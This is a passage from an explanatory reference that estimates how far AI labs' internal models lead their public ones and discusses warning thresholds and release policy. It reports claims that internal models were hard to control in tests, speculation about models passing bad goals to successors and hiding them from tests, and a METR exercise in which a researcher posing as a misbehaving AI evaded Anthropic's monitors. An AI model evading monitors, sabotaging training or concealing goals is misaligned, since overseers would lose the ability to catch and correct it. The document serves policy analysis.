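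The record is 4 points above Epoch AI's trend line, which reaches 168.8 on 3 December. If the later revision of the scores raised all the leading models by 2 or 3 points, as it did for Fable 5.1 and Astra, the real pace since June was 18 to 20 points a year, or 1.5 to 1.7 a month. The worked example uses 1.8 a month, which is slightly higher but reasonable if the labs' internal models are improving faster than their public ones.

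### What outsiders know about newer models

#### The models behind the releases

Model 4 is probably a separate model from Fable 5.2, even though their scores are less than a point apart. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 for trusted partners, and identified the snapshot it tested as "Model 3 Early". Model 4 had no known public release by early December.

METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before it published them on 9 November, so Anthropic had a version of the model for nearly seven weeks before the launch. METR judged that early version to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it seems to have been weaker than the finished product. dprkay noticed that Model 3 Early is within 1.7 points of a public model from the same date. The best public Claude model at the time scored 174.5 on the AECI,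 so Model 3 Early scored at most about 176, while Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 at launch.

Less is known about Google. According to Mantell and Stewart, it gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, so the release delay was at least 13 days. OpenAI has published no score for the internal model it used on the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That model may have been an early form of GPT-6.2 Astra, or it may still be unreleased.

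#### The Axios report

The most direct claim about the size of the gap is still Mills's report in Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The same sources, more than two dozen people, said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released.

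In the replies Axios published, neither company denied the difference in power. Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company may slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model in order to improve security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they came from more than one company. But the article gives no scores or dates of internal access. Its sources are anonymous, and people worried about a model are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Their wording is also vague. Many users would call Fable 5.2 far more powerful than Fable 5.1, and it scored about 7 points higher.

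The examples in the article don't show how large the gap is either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may partly reflect higher spending on computing power. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the summer, so the models responsible may have been released to the public since then. Mills also reports that internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, which is evidence against the largest gaps but is too vague to set a limit.

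How much this testimony should matter depends on how likely such an article would be for different gaps. Suppose it had a 30% chance of appearing if the gap was under 3 points, 60% if the gap was 3 to 10, and 80% if it was larger. These percentages are guesses, but they reflect that a moderate gap can alarm employees and a small one would alarm some of them. The table applies them to the worked example with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each gap's starting probability by the chance of the article appearing for that gap, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

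| Size of the gap | Probability before the article | Chance of such an article | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 points | 21% | 30% | 11% |
| 3 to 10 points | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Over 10 points | 20% | 80% | 28% |

The median rises from 5.4 to 6.3 points. Given the article, a very small gap is much less likely, but a very large one is only modestly more likely.

#### Anthropic's own scores

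Anthropic's unnamed internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI. The 6.9-point gap between it and Fable 5.2 is much stronger evidence, because the same company measured both models on the same scale.

AECI and ECI points currently seem to be about the same size. On the AECI, Fable 5.2 is 6.9 points above Mythos 5.1, which is presumably the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. On the ECI, Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Fable 5.2 can't have scored more than the record of 173, so the difference is at most 7. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are 2 points apart on the AECI and 3 on the ECI, but rounding matters more when the gap is this small. So 6.9 AECI points probably correspond to about 7 ECI points, though it could be a few points more or less.

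The score also fits Anthropic's trend. Model 4 scored 178.6 in late September, about ten weeks earlier. At the trend rate of 29 points a year, the company's best model should have gained 5.6 points by early December, and it gained 7.7. The 2.1-point difference is close to the typical error in METR's forecasting test.

### The estimate

The worked example gives a median of 5.4 points, with a range of a factor of 3.35 either way. Anthropic's scores give 6.9 points, and a factor of two either way seems a fair range for that estimate. The gap could be larger if OpenAI or Google has a better internal model than Anthropic, or smaller if GPT-6.2 Astra is better than Fable 5.2. Anthropic also hasn't made clear whether most of its staff could use the 186.3 model, and both scores contain measurement error.

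The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by the inverse square of the logarithm of its range factor. That logarithm is 0.69 for Anthropic's scores and 1.21 for the worked example, so they get 75% and 25% of the weight. The combined estimate is 6.5 points, with a 90% range from 3.6 to 12.

| Measure | Central estimate for early December 2026 | 90% range |
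|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 6.5 ECI points | 3.6 to 12 points |
| Lag | 3.5 months | 1.8 to 6.9 months |
| Length of software task at 50% success | 2 times the public model's | 1.5 to 4 times |

These figures are this reference's own calculation, and no company or research group has published them. They depend on judgements that others could reasonably make differently, especially the factor of two. The figures leave out the Axios article because it adds little once a score is available. Under the same assumptions as before, including it would raise the central estimate by less than 0.2 points.

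#### How the lag follows from the gap

A larger gap than expected means the lag is longer than estimated, the rate is higher, or both. The lag was the less certain of the two, so it gets most of the adjustment, rising from 3 months to 3.5. The rate rises only from 1.8 points a month to just under 1.9.

Dates from inside the companies are consistent with this. Model 4 came within a point of Fable 5.2's score in late September, which suggests a lag of about ten weeks if we count only Anthropic. If OpenAI's unreleased model was already as good on 8 September as today's public models are, the lag is at least three months. The longer figure is the relevant one because we measure the lag from when the first company reached that level. A lag of less than two months now looks unlikely.

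#### How task length follows from the lag

Two ways of converting the estimate into task length give somewhat different results. A lag of 3.5 months is 106 days, and time horizons have been doubling about every 120 days, so the internal model's horizon should be 1.8 times as long. Alternatively, each doubling has historically accompanied a gain of about 5 ECI points (14 points a year for 131 days), so a gap of 6.5 points is 1.3 doublings, which would make the horizon 2.5 times as long.

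The second figure is higher because the estimate assumes that progress on the ECI has recently sped up, while the 120-day doubling time doesn't assume the same speedup for time horizons. We can't yet tell from METR's tasks which is right for the newest models. The midpoint between the two figures on a log scale is a factor of about 2.1. If the best public model can do software tasks that take a person one working week, the best internal model can probably do tasks that take about two weeks, with a plausible range of one and a half to four weeks.

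### How new information should change the estimate

#### A new public model

Releasing a better public model shrinks the gap by the amount the model raises the public record. If a model scoring 176 on the ECI, 3 points above the old record, came out in mid-December and the companies' internal models stayed the same, the estimate would fall from 6.5 points to 3.5.

The gap could remain even if Anthropic released the 186.3 model. OpenAI already had a stronger model when it launched Astra, and another company could be in the same position. Outsiders would no longer have direct evidence about the internal frontier, so they would have to return to estimating the gap from the lag and the rate. The median of that estimate, 5.4 points, would probably be a little too high, since the gap tends to be smallest just after a major release.

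#### A period without releases

Each month without a better public model adds about 1.8 points to the estimate, if research continues at its recent pace. If no better model had come out by early February 2027, the central estimate would be about 10 points. The range should also widen, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making rapid progress in secret or has stopped to deal with a safety problem. Mills' report of delayed pre-training at Anthropic is an example of the latter.

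#### A newly disclosed score

A published score for another internal model should get more weight if it is on the same scale as the public scores. Suppose OpenAI disclosed an internal model that scored 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 either way. The same weighting rule would then raise the estimate to 8.5 points, with a range from 6.7 to 11.

Outsiders would learn less from a low score. If OpenAI's best internal model were only 2 points ahead, Anthropic's would still set the internal frontier. The disclosure would mainly rule out a large OpenAI lead, so it would lower the top of the range much more than the middle.

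Outsiders would also need to know whether the company tested both models with the same token budget. 新智元 reports that Model 4 read an average of 2.5 million tokens per task on ordinary benchmarks and 10 million on agentic coding, and that Anthropic had not yet reached the limit of what the model could do with more.

#### Checking the estimate later

If internal models are 3.5 months ahead and companies keep releasing new ones at about the same pace, the public should be able to use a model as good as December's best internal one in the second half of March 2027. Given the range for the lag, that date could fall between late January and early July. The simplest test is when a public Claude model scores about 186 on Anthropic's scale. An earlier date than predicted would suggest that the estimated lag was too long or that companies had sped up their releases. If Anthropic published the dates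 of internal access, they could show which.

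## What the gap means for warning thresholds and release policy

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds at which the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Regulators could write similar rules using index scores or task lengths. But anyone who checks a threshold against public models gets the warning late, because the labs' internal models cross it first. The delay equals the lag, which is estimated at about three and a half months for early December.

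### Setting the trigger lower

Outsiders can correct for the delay by acting when public models reach a lower score, the trigger:

trigger = threshold − capability gap − (rate of progress × time needed to prepare)

Suppose a regulator wants AI companies to tighten their security before any model reaches 180 on the ECI. The best public model scores 173 and, at recent rates, would take nearly four months to reach 180. If the best internal model is 6.5 points ahead, it is already at 179.5 and will reach 180 in about a week. The regulator would therefore have to act when a public model reaches 173.5. If the new security takes two months to install, the regulator would have to act 3.7 points earlier, at 169.8.

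For task length, the regulator divides the threshold by the gap instead of subtracting the gap from it. If the threshold is 160 hours, about a working month, and internal models can do tasks twice as long as public ones can, the trigger is 80 hours. Allowing two months for preparation lowers the trigger to about 56 hours if horizons double every 120 days.

The models of early 2026 show how this might have worked for a threshold of 16 hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's staff had used the model since 24 February, but Anthropic released nothing at that level to the public until June. An 8-hour trigger would have gone off with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February and had a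 horizon of about 12 hours. Staff got Mythos Preview only about three weeks later, and METR needs at least one or two of those weeks to test a model.

### Choosing the size of the margin

A margin equal to the central estimate of the gap is too small half the time. A regulator who wants to be safer can choose a margin higher in the uncertainty range, which for December runs from 3.6 to 12 points. The table applies this approach to the 180-point threshold, leaving out preparation time.

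| Margin | Trigger | Chance that an internal model has already passed 180 | Typical timing of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | almost 100% | 3.5 months late |
| 6.5 points | 173.5 | 50% | on time |
| 8.8 points | 171.2 | 20% | 1.2 months early |
| 12 points | 168 | 5% | 3 months early |

With the largest margin, nearly every alarm comes early. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, would have set off the 168-point trigger in September, when the best internal model was probably still well short of 180. Companies would have paid for three months of precautions against a model that did not exist. After a few such alarms, they might stop taking them seriously.

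The standard method shops use to decide how much stock to hold can also be used to choose the margin. If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, the best margin is the one whose chance of being large enough equals the harm from a month's lateness divided by the combined harm from a month's lateness and a month's earliness. If a month's lateness does four times as much harm as a month's earliness, that chance is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, and the margin is 8.8 points. The 12-point margin makes sense if lateness is 19 times as harmful as earliness, which is plausible for a threshold meant to prevent a catastrophe but not for one that only requires more paperwork.

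Public scores also rise only when a company launches a model, so they can jump past a trigger. In the autumn of 2026, the ECI record jumped from 169 to 173, so a trigger set at 170 would have gone off only at 173.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Companies can avoid the problem of the lag by testing their internal models against the thresholds. They still have to decide what to do when a measurement falls close to a threshold, as one did at Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

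Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

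On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. These included an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company had no plans to release it. An outsider who tracked only Claude releases would therefore have missed this more capable model.

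Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. On the threshold itself, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report, as quoted by Brinsa, that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

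METR read a private version of the report and published its review on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The private version was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

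There are decent reasons for Anthropic's wording. Its best estimate was below the threshold, and it expected any error to make that estimate too high. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, so a comparison with that period can exaggerate the increase, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained earlier pace. METR's later finding that progress had roughly doubled applies to October, not July.

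METR's objection is stronger, though, because an early warning should prompt preparation before anyone is certain, and a reader of the public sentence could not have guessed how close the estimate was to the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty. The true figure could be nearly 1.5 times the central estimate, based on METR's interval for the increase in Anthropic's pace. A company that wanted only a small chance of missing a real doubling would act when its estimate reached about 1.4, and Anthropic's estimate in August was well above that.

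By November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position. According to Cotra, the company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released Claude models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to defend, and they helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The gap between public and internal models can therefore hide a change in pace as well as a level of capability.

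Even with unusual access, METR was slow to warn. It published its judgment about the July models 113 days after 15 July, slightly longer than the estimated lag for December. At Anthropic's recent pace, its best models would have gained about 9 AECI points in that time.

An earlier review relied partly on the model being public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. The second kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model that never leaves the company. METR also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators of progress.

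### Whether to shorten the lag

Companies and governments can change the lag as well as allow a margin for it. Some people concerned about AI safety want companies to release internal models to the public sooner, while others want them to hold dangerous models back for longer.

#### Arguments for a small gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the June post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that safety rules aimed at release come too late. If an internal model with bad goals does a company's research, it can pass those goals on to its successor. This happens before the company tests the successor for release, and a sufficiently capable model could hide the problem from those tests. Delaying the public release doesn't prevent this. It also gives governments and researchers less time to understand what is coming, and concentrates power in the few people who can use the best models.

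The post recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It warns that several laws may delay release without slowing either. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model, and the EU's AI Act sets conditions for selling one in Europe. The worry is fair but incomplete, because SB 53 also requires developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, as Charnock and colleagues note.

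In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation on internal use that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Patel would amend this so that no model could help build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. In the stepwise industry described earlier, with a new model every three months and a two-month release delay, staff would get model 3 at month 0, the public at month 2, and the research teams at month 5. By then the public would already have model 4, a newer model than the research teams could use. Staff might still be testing something better, so the capability gap would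 not disappear.

Amodei's version would also affect the gap, though less directly. It would slow internal progress, so each month of lag would mean a smaller capability difference between public and internal models. It would also weaken one motive for delaying releases, because launching a model takes away less research time if researchers have to wait for it anyway.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of wide ranges, and the first assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly" better models, companies could get around it by improving in small steps. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026),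 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate.

#### Arguments for holding models back

The main argument for delaying a model's release is the risk of misuse. Criminals can use a released model, and companies can't be sure its safeguards will stop a determined user who wants help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A delay also gives defenders time to prepare, though how much that helps depends on who has the model in the meantime.

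*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game-theoretic model of hacking. An AI company first decides how long to withhold a new model from attackers. Then a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws in one-week rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can also work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw.

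Each step has a chance of success per week that depends on the AI model. With Opus 4.6, for instance, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance each week of turning it into an exploit. With Mythos Preview the chance is 26%. A step with a 26% weekly chance takes 1 ÷ 0.26, or 3.8 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring the backwards route, gives these times:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
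|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A better model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but if both get it at the same time, the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch usually comes first. In the full game, attack frequency is 0.34 when both sides have Mythos Preview and 0.26 when the attacker is a generation behind. After accounting for the downsides of delay, Landolt and colleagues find that the best period of defender-only access is 24 weeks.

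The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances, and the penalty for delay is an assumption. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. Still, when Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated chances within their uncertainty, a head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. In a real example, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

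The game doesn't support keeping a model fully internal, because defenders would then have only the old model too. It also assumes that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. In practice, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public in July, 13 weeks after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, and nearly matched that model on ExploitBench. OpenAI's safeguards may have kept that ability from most attackers, but a company acting alone can't guarantee a 24-week head start.

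#### How each side answers the other

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that models at the level of Mythos pose little risk of catastrophe and that partner programmes leave out most of the people who could defend against misuse. Long delays may also end in a sudden jump in public capability, which society is less prepared for than a series of small steps.

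Patel replies that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, because if a company's monitors can't catch a user who wants a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model's training. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. A METR researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

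However, a company has much more control over internal use of a model than over use by millions of customers. It knows who its staff are, can record everything an internal model does, and can switch the model off. After release, a single customer who succeeds in misusing the model might be enough to cause a disaster. So a model could be safe enough for closely supervised research and still be unsafe to sell. Patel's rule would then forbid the research too, which Patel would see as a benefit but a company in a race would see as a serious drawback.

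Release also helps competitors, who can use a public model in their own research or train cheaper models to imitate it. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of its own proposal. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research. That would protect the company's lead, but it would also preserve the gap in the skill that matters most for self-improvement and deprive outside safety researchers of a useful assistant.

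If a company combined the two approaches, giving defenders 168 days alone with a model and then waiting for 90 days of public use, it could not use the model for research until eight and a half months after the partner launch. A shorter head start, given only for models with unusual hacking ability, seems easier to combine with a limit on internal use. Landolt and colleagues' model does not cover that limit, because the company in it does no research of its own.

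### Measuring the gap directly

Regulators would not need most of these margins if companies published the right numbers. The most useful would be each new internal model's score on a shared index and the date when most staff could use it. Subtracting the best public model's score from the internal score would give the gap, and comparing the dates would give the lag.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies report benchmark results for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Reporting after major updates matters because 90 days of progress now adds about 5.5 ECI points, nearly the whole estimated gap. The two benchmarks they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, are too few to place a model on the ECI, which requires at least four usable scores. A company would have to add others and test its internal and public models with the same token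 budget.

Companies have reasons to be reluctant to disclose scores. Competitors can learn from a score that a new training run has succeeded, and a high one may push them to go faster. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage such risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. A single index score reveals little about how a company built the model, and Anthropic has already published one for an unreleased model.

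A company that reports its own scores still decides what to leave out. Amodei conceded this in September, writing of Anthropic's long public reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

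Outside reviewers have so far had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace went much deeper but still relied on the company's own scores, and Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

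To measure the gap independently, evaluators would have to run a company's best internal and public models on the same tasks. They could then publish only the difference in scores and the date, while the company kept its methods secret. If they did this at every company with a frontier model, regulators could base the margin on the measured gap and add only the time they need to prepare.
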